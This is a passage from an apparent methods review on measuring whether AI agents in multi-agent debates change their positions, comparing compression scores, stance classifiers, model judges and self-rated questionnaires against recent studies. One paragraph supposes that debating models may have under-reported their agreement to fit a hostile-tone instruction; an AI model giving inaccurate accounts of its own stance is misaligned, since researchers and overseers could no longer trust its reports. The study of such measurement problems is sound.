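Longer blocks would serve the method's purpose better. *Beyond Typical Strings* (2026) describes a default of 12 bits, which allows 4,096 kinds of block. In *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) note that for any fixed block size, the contribution of the different kinds of block is bounded, however long the text. With 4-bit blocks, a text reaches that bound within a few sentences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe the method as accurate for strings of up to several hundred bits, but a 200-word comment has nearly 10,000 bits.

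The score also ignores most of the order of a text. "I support the ban and oppose the bypass" and "I oppose the ban and support the bypass" get the same score, although an agent that moved from one to the other would have reversed two positions. One passage of the supplement mentions overlapping blocks, but these would not change the result, because "support" and "oppose" have a space on either side in both sentences.

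The table shows the method applied to the four statements about the car ban. All four contain the same 15 kinds of block, so the constants cancel and the differences between scores are exact.

| Statement | Position on the ban | Characters | Sum of log₂ nᵢ | Difference from (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Calm support | For | 51 | 30.3 | – |
| (b) Angry support | For | 65 | 36.1 | 5.8 |
| (c) Long support | For | 195 | 57.1 | 26.8 |
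| (d) Calm opposition | Against | 54 | 32.0 | 1.6 |

Statement (d), the only one that opposes the ban, is the closest to (a). Most of the 1.6 bits come from the extra word "not". Replacing just the word "support" with "oppose" in (a) changes the score by only 0.2 bits. A single word also has less effect in a longer text. In a 1,200-character comment with the same mix of letters as (c), adding "not" would change the score by less than 0.1 bits.

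Length explains nearly all of the difference between (a) and (c). If both had the same mix of letters, the difference would have been 15 × log₂(195 / 51), or 29.0 bits, close to the actual 26.8.

In short texts, formatting can affect compressed length more than the position the text takes. The block missing from all four statements is 1010, which occurs in the letters "j" and "z", the colon, the asterisk and the line break. Adding one colon to (a) would add the whole constant for that block.

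The index divides each change in the score by the range of scores. If comments run from 50 to 400 words, the range is three doublings, or about 48 bits. An agent that follows a 200-word comment with a 100-word one loses a third of its complexity stability, and its index falls by 0.1. An agent that reverses its position in a comment of the same length loses almost none. If all comments had between 200 and 400 words, the range would be 16 bits, and going from the longest to the shortest would lower the index by the full 0.3. One very short comment can therefore widen the range and reduce the effect of every other change in length.

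Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues compare a rise in complexity to the difference between a simple statement and a nuanced essay. The score would probably differ between the two, but mainly because essays are longer. Models whose comments vary a lot in length will look easier to influence than models whose comments stay about the same length. Cutting all comments to the same length would remove this effect, but the score would then depend on little more than which letters the agents used.

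### Length and genre also affect gzip

The gzip ratio depends on text length even though it divides by it, because a longer text gives the program more earlier strings to refer back to. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), gzip reduced a set of full news articles, averaging 452 words, to 38% of their original size, but reduced the first three sentences of the articles, averaging 76 words, to 42%. The paper warns that scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ. As a crude remedy, it cuts all texts to the length of the shortest, but anyone who later adds a source with shorter texts has to recalculate every score.

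In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compared continuations of the same passages by people and by six language models, keeping only those with 466 to 489 words to control for length. The models' texts were more compressible on average. Documents made of randomly chosen words were the least compressible, so a high ratio of compressed to original length is not evidence of a well-developed argument.

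The difference depended on the kind of text. Hadad and colleagues also compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model rewrites, and found that Grokipedia's articles were more compressible only beyond a certain number of sentences. When they compared Reddit with Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents write everything, the Moltbook posts were slightly less compressible over a limited range of lengths. The researchers suggest that prompts for casual conversation may lead models to write less regularly.

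Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, also found machine text less compressible, with a ratio of 0.587 against 0.541 for human text in a sample of 200. They don't report matching the texts for length, so the two results may not conflict. But if length and genre can reverse a comparison between people and machines, they can easily produce a difference between two comments by one agent. If an agent opens a debate with a long, orderly essay and then replies briefly, its replies will probably have a higher ratio whether or not it has changed its mind.

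### Text that follows from its own history

Compression is better suited to the narrower task of measuring how much a conversation repeats itself. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of up to 1,000 rounds among three copies of a model, with no set topic, roles or goals. Their main experiment used five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs of each. Vocabulary kept growing, but embeddings of the text soon stopped moving away from their starting point. The last 500 rounds had an average cosine distance of only 0.192 from the first ten.

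The researchers used gzip to check whether later text followed more closely from what came before. They measured how many bytes each stretch of new text added to the compressed history of its run:

cost = C(history + new text) − C(history)

They then divided the original size of the new text by the number of bytes it added to the compressed file. If 10,000 bytes of new text add 2,500 bytes, the result is 4. This ratio was higher late in a run than early on, by 4.1 on average and by 2.6 in the median run.

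Kong and colleagues tested whether the rise could be explained by models writing more regular text after hundreds of rounds, whatever they wrote before. They replaced each run's history with that of another run of the same model, or with its own history in shuffled or reversed order. Between early and late stretches, the true history's advantage grew by 0.0067 over another run's history, 0.0140 over the shuffled history and 0.0144 over the reversed one. This is a much better design than comparing one comment's score with the next, because it separates the effect of a conversation's own past from general habits of style.

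The increases are small, however. They are probably fractions of the original text size, and if so, the smallest is less than 1%. A rise in the main figure from 3 to about 7 would mean that the compressed length fell from 33% to 14% of the original size. Most of the extra compressibility would then also have appeared with a foreign history, which suggests that it came mainly from general regularity.

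The comparisons with shuffled and reversed histories are also narrower tests than they seem, because gzip can only refer back to the previous 32 KB of text. Reordering a long history therefore mainly changes which earlier passages are close enough for gzip to use. An advantage for the true order may mean only that neighbouring passages resemble each other more than distant ones do. Kong and colleagues report an effect in the same direction with other compressors and other amounts of history, so it is unlikely that one setting produced the result.

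None of this measures agreement, and Kong and colleagues do not claim it does. The agents had no set proposition to take a position on. Even in a debate, repetition would not show agreement. If one agent wrote "The ban would make the streets safer" in every round and another always replied "The ban would not make the streets safer", each new message would add almost nothing to the compressed file after a few rounds, although the agents never agreed. Agents that did come to agree could give new reasons every time, and their messages would remain hard to compress.

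Repetition does not show that agents influenced one another either. When Kong and colleagues had a single model continue from its own output, its embeddings also moved away from the start at first and then levelled off. In another experiment, they trained a model to produce more diverse text, and separate runs became more different from one another only because each had started to repeat its own nonsense.

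### Repetition on Moltbook

Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, studied repetition among agents outside the laboratory, using about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks of activity on Moltbook. To see whether agents wrote the same thing everywhere, they took agents with at least ten comments and calculated the average compression distance across 30 random pairs of each agent's comments. The median across agents was 0.833. Of these agents, 67.5% scored 0.8 or more, which the researchers interpret as varied output, and 3.6% scored below 0.5.

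The researchers warn that compression distance is unreliable for short texts, and the median comment had only 22 tokens, so they used shared vocabulary instead to test whether comments were relevant to the posts they answered. The same warning applies to their variety scores. Gzip, for instance, adds 18 bytes to every file. If two comments with nothing in common each compress to 80 bytes plus those 18, the joined text takes 178 bytes and the distance is (178 − 98) / 98, or about 0.82. A score near the median can therefore come from comments that share nothing. This supports the conclusion that most agents didn't copy and paste, but it makes finer comparisons between agents doubtful.

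Shekkizhar and Earle also measured how much each comment added to the ones above it. They divided the increase in the thread's compressed size by the compressed size of the comment alone, so 100% means entirely new and 0% means entirely redundant. In 20,000 threads, the average fell to 38.9% by the 15th comment and 13.2% by the 30th.

This curve could have the same shape even if agents were not coming round to a shared view. Any comment becomes easier to compress as the text above it grows, because common words and phrases will already have appeared there. The 30th position also represents unusually long threads, since 95% of posts received no more than 24 comments. Some agents commented repeatedly on the same post, in one case 1,002 times, and an agent that repeats itself makes a thread easier to compress without agreeing with anyone.

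Shekkizhar and Earle conclude instead that the agents mostly wrote alongside one another without engaging. They chose 2,000 comments to cover different levels of relevance, and a model judge classed 28% of them as spam and 22% as off-topic. Only 5% of all comments on the platform were replies to another comment. Low novelty in such threads is better evidence that agents posted boilerplate than that they persuaded one another.

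### "Semantic compression" among annotators

Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, use the word "compression" in another sense. Groups of two, three or five models discussed what short thematic label to give to each of 500 online comments, in 7,500 discussions of one to five rounds. The researchers turned the labels into embeddings and estimated their *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. They interpret a fall in this number as "semantic compression":

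| Models in the group | Dimension before discussion | Dimension at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.55 | 13.11 |
| 3 | 7.94 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 7.66 | 0.42 |

The estimate depends on the distances from each label to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the share of labels whose second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first should be 2⁻ᵈ. That is half the labels on a line (d = 1) and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. A dimension of 0.42 corresponds to about three quarters. A value below 1 is hard to interpret as the number of ways labels can vary, but near-identical labels would produce one, because a label's nearest neighbour is then extremely close to it.

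The large falls may therefore mostly show that models copied each other's wording. The steepest fall came in the first round of discussion, when the models could first copy each other. The estimates also differed by group size before any discussion, so comparisons between groups of different sizes don't reflect influence alone.

When the task is to choose a label, copying is stronger evidence of agreement than it would be in a debate, because models that choose the same label agree on the label. They may still interpret the comment differently, and the discussion may not have improved their answer. In one case, the models replaced five different labels, one of which named both compassion fatigue and blame for policy, with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which Parfenova and colleagues consider a loss of nuance. In another, the models settled on "Challenging Sexist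 Stereotypes in Media", which kept the central meaning of their first suggestions. Word overlap between the labels rose sharply in both cases, and the researchers could distinguish the two outcomes only by reading the labels.

Parfenova and colleagues also plot the models' "opinions" over time. They define an opinion as a message's position along the direction in which all the embeddings vary most. The 500 comments cover many subjects, so this direction may separate subjects more than views. If so, models discussing the same comment would appear to share an opinion as soon as they used the same words for its subject.

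## Position labels assigned by classifiers and language models

Sentiment, ordinary embedding distance and compressed length are all computed from the text alone. *Stance detection* also takes a target, such as the car ban, and labels the text as in favour of it, against it or neither. The third label, which researchers call "neutral" or "none", covers balanced views, texts about something else and texts too vague to judge. To detect a change of position, researchers label an agent's statements at two points in a debate and compare the labels, or they show a language model both statements and ask whether the conclusion has changed.

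### Three ways to assign a label

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. Burnham suggests at least 1,000 to 2,000 examples for each topic, spread evenly over the labels. The labels can reflect facts that the texts leave out. For instance, some people who labelled tweets about Donald Trump counted praise for the television network Univision as opposition to Trump, apparently because they knew of a dispute between the two. A classifier can learn that connection, but it needs new examples for each new topic.

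An entailment model needs no training examples on the topic because it has already learned to identify whether one text supports another. The researcher pairs a message with a hypothesis such as "The author supports the ban", and the model classifies the message as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. A message entails a hypothesis if a human reader would infer the hypothesis from it, even without logical proof. Burnham recommends starting with these models because they need little computing power and give results that are easy to reproduce. But they interpret texts literally, and could miss that, among American conservatives, "come and take it" expresses support for gun ownership.

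A prompted language model receives the message, the target and a plain description of the labels. It has more background knowledge and can use a whole conversation as context, but Burnham considers its results harder to reproduce.

If they work as intended, all three methods will label the four statements about the car ban like this:

| Statement | "The author supports the ban" | Label | Change from (a) |
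|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Calm support | Entailed | Favour | – |
| (b) Angry support | Entailed | Favour | None |
| (c) Long support | Entailed | Favour | None |
| (d) Calm opposition | Contradicted | Against | Reversal |

A valid measure should give these results, but VADER, the simplified embedding and compressed length all failed to. The statements are an easy test, though, because each takes a clear side in its first sentence. The labels are also coarse, so an agent that went from enthusiasm for the ban to grudging acceptance would still be labelled as in favour.

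The label also depends on the target. If the target were "safer streets" instead of the ban, (d) would no longer count as opposition, because its author may want safer streets but doubt that the ban would bring them.

### A debate with assigned tones

Tone and position often change together in a debate. An agent that comes to reject a proposal may also start to write about it more harshly, and researchers cannot tell from the transcript alone which change a score reflects. They can separate the two by assigning each agent a tone regardless of its position.

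Qian (2026) did this in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* with committees of two or three models that discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys. The three-member committees were three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra; three different GPT-5.6 models; and GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from different developers. The two-member committees paired models from these same groups.

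Each model first answered alone, choosing one of the survey's options and explaining its position in a paragraph. The models then took turns replying to one another. On each turn, the model received an instruction to be friendly, an instruction to be hostile or no instruction about tone. Qian fixed the sequence of tones before the debates began and balanced it across questions. Along with its reply, the model recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering, which option it now chose and what its position was. The other models saw only the reply.

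Qian measured change by turn and over the whole debate. The option and paragraph from each turn were compared with those the model gave the last time it spoke, or with its initial answer. For the whole debate, Qian compared the model's first and last answers. A model that changed its option and later changed back would count as changing twice by turn but not over the debate. A model judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the paragraphs without being given the tone. It classified the position as the same, as having new reasons or qualifications but the same conclusion, or as having a different conclusion.

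The table shows the results for the two-member debates. The first three columns of figures give the share of replies in which the model reported strong agreement with the other member's message.

| Line-up | Friendly | No instruction | Hostile | Turns with a changed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Different developers | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

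The difference in agreement also appeared in the text of the replies. Gemini rated a sample of them on the same four-point scale, without seeing the tone instruction or the model's own rating, and its rating matched the model's own in 82 to 92% of cases. Yet over whole debates, including those with three members, the models kept their first answer to the survey questions in 92 to 97% of comparisons.

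Qian doesn't report changes of option separately for each tone, but the totals limit how large the effect of tone can have been. Each tone applied to about a third of the turns. If every change in the same-family debates had happened under one tone, the rate would have been about 16% for that tone and zero for the others. The share of turns showing strong agreement, however, differed by 61 to 76 percentage points between the friendly and hostile tones. A researcher who inferred the speakers' positions from their agreement with each other would have found large shifts of opinion, although few occurred.

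Part of that gap comes from models following instructions that covered more than tone. The friendly instructions were to concede points readily, and the hostile ones were to look for weaknesses and not to agree just to be agreeable. An experiment on tone alone would give every model the same rules about conceding and vary only how warmly each was told to write.

In a further experiment, Qian changed the argument instead. In 300 cases from the two-member debates between different developers' models, Qian privately instructed one model to oppose the other's conclusion. The share of recipients that leaned towards disagreement rose from 26% in the original debates to 76%, but the share that changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

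The models' positions may be less firm than they look, because each model had its own first answer in its prompt. Qian measured the probability that Qwen3.8-27B would choose the option it had settled on. It was 46% when the prompt contained only the question and 93% when the prompt also contained the discussion, including the model's own answer. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, not to the debate. A model that stays consistent with what it has already written will seldom switch, even if it had no strong preference at first.

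### Checking the label of a change

Qian's checks on the judge, Gemini, were encouraging but small. Claude Opus 5.5, as a second judge, agreed with Gemini on 44 of 50 replies, and an author of the study did so on 43. For the position paragraphs, the two models agreed in 48 of 50 comparisons on whether the conclusion had changed, but Qian reports no human check of these labels, and both models could have made the same mistakes.

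The options provide some further support, since they changed about as often as the judge found a new conclusion. But the two measures are not independent, because each model wrote its option and its paragraph in a single response and was told to keep them consistent.

A correct label can still exaggerate a change. Qian reproduces one exchange, chosen at random from 11 in which a model strongly agreed with an objection and switched options. The question was whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. GPT-5.6 Terra had chosen "not a moral issue". Inkling objected that this answer could sound like an evasion in a survey, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Terra argued both before and after the switch that same-sex relationships should meet the same standards as heterosexual ones, so its interpretation of the question had changed more than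 its view of homosexuality.

### Concessions

Argument mining breaks a text into claims, the premises that support or attack them, and the links between the two, which helps to describe concessions. A speaker who writes "You make a fair point that shops would lose customers, but I still support the ban" accepts a premise that counts against the ban but still supports it. The message is in favour of two targets, the claim about shops and the ban, but only the label for the ban shows the speaker's position on the debate question.

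The distinction matters for agents because they often concede points. In one of Qian's debates, two models, Terra and Inkling, both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under the hostile instruction, Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons while strongly agreeing with its conclusion. Inkling then admitted that it had gone too far in treating university as a fundamental right, and it rewrote its paragraph but kept the same answer option. It would be a mistake to count either model's criticism as opposition, or Inkling's admission as a change of side.

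Concessions are some evidence that a model has changed its position. Qian looked at turns in which a model had just received a reply that leaned towards disagreement. If the model then strongly agreed with that reply, it always switched options in the same-model and same-family debates, and switched in 55% of cases in the debates between different developers' models. These figures come from only 16 to 20 turns for each type of debate. If the model kept leaning towards disagreement, it switched in at most 3.1% of cases. Models that leaned towards agreement switched in 17.5% of cases in the debates between different developers' models. A strong concession is therefore a good reason to check whether a model has changed its position, but it is not reliable enough to replace that check.

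Positions are harder to label in longer messages. For researchers who need to divide a long document, Burnham recommends classifying each sentence separately to keep out irrelevant material. In a debate, this can separate "You make a fair point" from a following sentence that begins with "but". A labeller given only the first sentence cannot detect that the speaker is about to reject the conclusion.

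### People who mark their own changes of view

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView, which supplied the topics for Reza's debates, records changes of opinion without relying on a researcher's interpretation. When a reply changes a poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta" and explains what was different about the argument.

A person whose view has changed gives a delta to the particular reply that changed it. The same discussion usually contains replies that received no delta, including some that the poster thanked or partly accepted, which makes it a good test for a stance labeller. Researchers could remove the deltas and any explicit announcements of a change, then check whether the labeller finds more change in the poster's stance after the replies that received deltas than after the others. A labeller that responded equally to "good point, but" and to a real change would fail the test.

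The delta has several weaknesses as a criterion. The forum accepts partial changes, so a poster may award a delta after changing their mind about a single premise and still keep the conclusion. A delta doesn't record how strongly the poster held the opinion before or after. A missing delta is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because people can leave the discussion, change their minds a week later or prefer not to admit a change. Even a sincere poster may be wrong about which reply changed their mind.

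People who post on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. They have volunteered to have their views challenged, so the share who award deltas is weak evidence of how often people in general change their minds, and weaker evidence for agents. Researchers could ask agents to award deltas too, but these would be reported positions, and an agent may award them out of politeness.

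### Accuracy in 2026

Current language models label most texts correctly without training for the task. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested several on 3,006 English examples and 2,584 examples from Chinese conversations, with reasoning turned off in the general-purpose models. Jev is a specialised model that chooses between fixed options. The last row shows a small model that the researchers trained on labelled examples from each dataset.

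| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| Jev | 78.1% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 79.3% | 61.0% |

All the targets in the Chinese test were new to Jev, the trained model, and its accuracy fell by 18 points, while GPT-5.6's fell by only four. The Chinese test also differed from the English one in language and in requiring the models to follow a conversation. Still, a debate between agents is more like the Chinese test than the English one, and the English results would not have shown that Jev would do so much worse than GPT-5.6.

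Older results also show lower scores on unfamiliar targets. In the 2016 competition based on the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled, the best system scored 67.8 on five targets with training examples. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (Jamadi Khiabani and Zubiaga, 2024) reports a best score of 56.3 on Donald Trump, for whom the organisers supplied no labelled examples.

But an unfamiliar topic is only one source of difficulty. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on Arabic tweets in which all the test topics were new. The winning system scored 89.9 on women driving, a topic related to women's empowerment, which was in the training data. On two unrelated topics, electric cars and a three-term school year, the best score was 94.0. Albalawi and colleagues caution that the comparison is not controlled. About 70% of the tweets about the school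 year opposed it, often bluntly, while those about women driving were evenly divided and contained more sarcasm and conditional support.

In the Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 also had a lower F-score when the target was a full claim (70.7) than when it was a noun phrase (78.0). Agents usually debate full claims, such as "The city should ban cars from its centre", which can contain conditions and negations that a labeller has to interpret correctly.

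### Most errors involve the middle label

GPT-5.6 mislabelled 655 of the Chinese examples, confusing favour with against in only 35 and making errors that involved the neutral label in the other 620. Jev confused favour with against 373 times. When a strong model assigns the labels, a recorded switch between favour and against is therefore much more trustworthy than a recorded move into or out of neutral.

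A comparison over time uses two labels, and either may be wrong. If each label has a 25% chance of error and the errors are independent, an agent that never changes position will receive two different labels more than a third of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier will tend to make the same error twice when an agent's style is steady. It could still easily exceed the 4 to 5% of turns in which Qian's models switched options. Counting only complete reversals would avoid most of these false changes, but it would miss agents that moved from support to doubt.

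Competition scores can hide errors on text with no clear stance. *StanceEval 2026* ranks systems by the average of their F-scores for favour and against. The top system on the topic of women driving scored 89.9 on that measure, but 66.5 when the average included the F-score for tweets with no clear stance. Systems often assigned a side to news headlines, factual reports and rhetorical questions.

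Indirect statements tend to cause the opposite error. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, had a language model rate texts from 0 to 4 on seven kinds of difficulty, including whether the text names the target, whether it uses irony and how much background knowledge it requires. They combined the ratings into an index:

index = 0.65 × (mean rating / 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating / 4)

The second term of the index gives weight to a single severe obstacle. A text with one rating of 4 and six of 0 has an index of 0.44, just below 0.45, where Niu and Zhang's middle range begins. Among texts that took a side, accuracy was 75.5% for those with an index below 0.45, 60.5% for those in the middle range, and 32.3% for those at 0.70 or above. In the hardest group of tweets, 68 of the 87 that opposed their target received the label "none".

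Niu and Zhang tested older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones probably recognise more indirect statements. Better instructions did not solve the problem for the older models. On the hardest tweets, a plain prompt produced the right label 58.3% of the time, and adding worked examples or having several models debate the label reduced this to 47.1%. Niu and Zhang suggest that many of these tweets do not contain enough information to determine the writer's position.

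An agent in a debate can stop stating its position without changing its opinion. It may open with "I oppose the ban" and spend later turns on delivery vans, bus timetables and the previous speaker's figures. Albalawi and colleagues describe the same difficulty with tweets that oppose electric cars by discussing the power grid or the cost of batteries, without naming the cars. If a labeller marks the opening as "against" and the later turns as "neutral", the agent appears to have moderated its view. If this happens with several agents, the group appears to be moving towards the centre.

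Irony can cause a system to assign the opposite label. Albalawi and colleagues found that users often expressed opposition through mock congratulations, which systems trained on sentiment labelled as support. In the car debate, "Wonderful, another ban to save us all" could be mislabelled in the same way. Large models with explicit guidance handled irony better.

### What else affects a model judge

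A model judge's labels may also depend on how a text is written. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, sorted real posts by readability, using a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. They also sorted tweets about American politicians by whether a program classified the English as African American or standard. Each group in their samples contained equal numbers of supportive and opposing posts.

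The researchers then compared how often a model recognised support in each group of posts. If it correctly labels 80% of supportive posts in simple English and 60% of those in complex English, the difference is 0.2. An unbiased labeller would have a difference of about zero. The models tended to associate simple writing with support for marijuana. Dialect had little effect overall, though the models showed some tendency to associate African American English with opposition to Trump.

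The study covers GPT-3.5 and four small open models, so the size of these effects may not apply to current judges. It also compares different posts instead of simple and complex versions of the same post, and the simple posts may argue differently from the complex ones. Still, if an agent's sentences became shorter during a debate about marijuana, a judge with this bias could wrongly record growing support, whereas a constant bias would largely cancel out when researchers compared two labels.

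Length and politeness could cause similar errors. Language models that grade answers often favour longer ones, but this does not show that they would label a longer message as more supportive. Qian told the judge, Gemini, to ignore politeness, but it may not have done so. In two-member debates between copies of one model, Gemini labelled 7.2% of replies as showing more agreement than the model had reported and 1.5% as showing less. Courteous wording might have misled Gemini, or the models might have under-reported their agreement to comply with the hostile instruction. Comparing the mismatches for each tone would help distinguish these explanations.

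A judge's own opinion is harder to rule out. A judge that favours the ban might interpret an ambiguous message as supportive because that seems the more reasonable view. Qian chose a judge from a different developer than any of the debaters, which prevents a model from grading its own replies, but models from different developers may share opinions. A direct test would use pairs of statements that match in length, tone and clarity but take opposite sides. If the judge made more mistakes on one side, and a judge with the opposite opinion made more on the other, opinion would be the likely cause. Rewriting the same pairs to be longer or more polite would test whether length or politeness also affects the labels.

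### When the context changes and the speaker does not

A judge often needs the surrounding conversation, because a statement such as "I agree with the last speaker" has no clear stance without it. But the context may influence the label more than it should. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, using 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama.

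In one study, researchers hid one user's final message and had a language model (GPT-5.2 in the main results) predict whether that user would be positive, neutral or negative about the AI model after the conversation. A second model then rewrote the last message from someone else, leaving the user's own words unchanged, and the first model predicted again.

With the labels scored as −1, 0 and 1, the average prediction for the original conversations was 0.179. The rewritten messages changed it as follows:

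| Revision of the other person's message | Change in the average |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 |
| Clearer explanation | +0.031 |
| New arguments for the AI model | +0.080 |
| Persuasive meme | +0.088 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last two changes as increases of 45% and 49%, but those percentages are large partly because the starting average was small. The average would rise by 0.08 if 8 users in 100 moved one step, for instance from neutral to positive. The researchers found a similar pattern in 1,200 conversations about nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and SpaceX's stock market listing.

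Paraphrasing had almost no effect on the average, which suggests that the model was responding to the new arguments, not the wording. But when Zhang and colleagues regenerated the paraphrases with different settings, 7 to 8% of the predicted labels differed from the first set. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average and still produce false changes of opinion for individual users.

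No user saw the rewritten messages in this experiment, so the model's prediction changed but no user's position did. The changed prediction was not necessarily an error, because the prompt asked the model to consider how the arguments might influence the user, and a good new argument is a reason to expect some influence. But if a researcher uses such predictions in place of real people, the predicted user becomes the agent, and the same answer is both the agent's opinion and the measurement of it. If two such answers differ, the researcher cannot tell from them whether the agent was persuaded or the instrument was sensitive to context.

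Zhang and colleagues also labelled the original, complete conversations using a prompt that told the model to judge only from the user's own statements. Applying that prompt to the rewritten conversations would test the instrument by itself. Any change in the label would be a mistake, unless the user's words referred back to the rewritten message. Researchers could run the same check on a debate between agents by replacing a neighbour's message, leaving the agent's own messages unchanged and running the judge again.

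## Opinions that agents report about themselves

A researcher can ask an agent to rate its own position instead of using an embedding or model judge to infer it from the agent's messages, and the length of those messages isn't part of the measurement. But the answer depends on how the question is worded, and some models agree with almost any statement. The agent's prompt also still contains the discussion, and sometimes its own earlier ratings, which can influence its answer.

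### Items worded in reverse

Questionnaire designers have long countered *agreement bias*, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, by wording some items so that a supporter of the proposition would reject them. A questionnaire about the car ban might include "The ban would make the streets safer" and "The ban would ruin local shops". Before averaging, the researcher reverses the answers to the items that oppose the ban. On a five-point scale, the researcher subtracts each of these answers from 6, so a 4 becomes a 2.

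| Agent | Items for the ban | Items against | Items against, turned round | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate supporter | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Strong supporter | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong supporter, one step more agreeable | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Strong opponent | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong opponent, one step more agreeable | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |

An agent that answers 4 to every item scores a neutral 3. If all the items had favoured the ban, the agent would have scored 4 and looked like a supporter.

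The remedy works less well at the ends of the scale. A moderate supporter who became one step more agreeable would answer 5 and 3, which still gives a score of 4. But a strong supporter can't go above 5, so extra agreeableness shows up only in the reversed items and lowers the score. If agents become more agreeable as a discussion goes on, strong supporters and strong opponents will therefore appear to move towards each other. A score of 3 can come from neutral answers or from agreement with both sides, and only the answers to the separate items show which.

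### Six models with and without discussion

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, used a questionnaire of this kind in discussions about government subsidies for electric vehicles. Each group consisted of ten agents that ran on the same model. A one-sentence persona gave each agent its starting position, for example that of a rural mechanic who doubts that electric vehicles are practical. In each of 20 rounds, the agents read one another's last statements, wrote new ones and rated six items from 1 to 7. Three items favoured subsidies and three opposed them. The score is

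score = Σ wₖsₖ(qₖ − 4) / (3 Σ wₖ)

where qₖ is the answer to item k, wₖ is the item's weight, and sₖ is +1 for items that favour subsidies and −1 for the others. The score runs from −1 to 1, and an agent that answers 6 to everything gets 0.

Agreement bias probably had little effect on the results. Correlations between answers to the two sets of items ranged from −0.83 to −0.95, as expected if agents respond to the content, and only 1 to 1.5% of the questionnaires had the same answer to every item.

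However, the items could be more direct. They cover reasons, such as whether subsidies mainly benefit wealthier buyers who would have bought an electric car anyway, but not whether the government should subsidise electric vehicles. An agent could agree with that claim about wealthier buyers and still support subsidies. If the items have equal weights, moving from 2 to 6 on that item lowers the score by 4/18, or 0.22, which is close to the largest effect of discussion in the study.

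Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also ran a control condition in which agents kept their personas and filled in the questionnaire 20 times without writing or reading any statements. This control considerably changes the interpretation of the results. The table shows the spread (standard deviation) of positions in groups that mixed moderate and firmer personas. The spread was 0.47 at the start.

| Model | Final spread without discussion | Final spread with discussion | Difference |
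|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | +0.09 |

Without the control, in which agents didn't talk, discussion would appear to make the agents of all six models converge. Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without talking. Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended closer together when they didn't talk, so discussion seems to have preserved some of their disagreement. GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart on their own, so a before-and-after comparison understates how much discussion drew them together.

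The control also weakens one of the study's claims. When the researchers gave agents group labels tied to their starting positions, the spread among GPT-4.1 agents rose to 0.58, which they describe as outright polarisation. But GPT-4.1 agents without labels or discussion had reached 0.60. The labels therefore aren't needed to explain the rise, though they may have stopped discussion from reducing the spread.

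The researchers use the term *alignment drift* for an agent's loss of its assigned position under discussion. They measured it most directly in groups of five committed supporters and five committed opponents, by the average distance between an agent's starting and final scores:

| Model | Distance without discussion | Distance with discussion | Difference | Agents still on their own side after discussion |
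|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 60% |

About half of the movement in Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remains after subtracting the control. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its own side, so the changes of side are good evidence that discussion had an effect. The last column makes these changes look larger than they were. Only 20% of Claude Opus 5 agents crossed the midpoint, and the other 20% presumably finished exactly on it, which the formula also counts as leaving a side.

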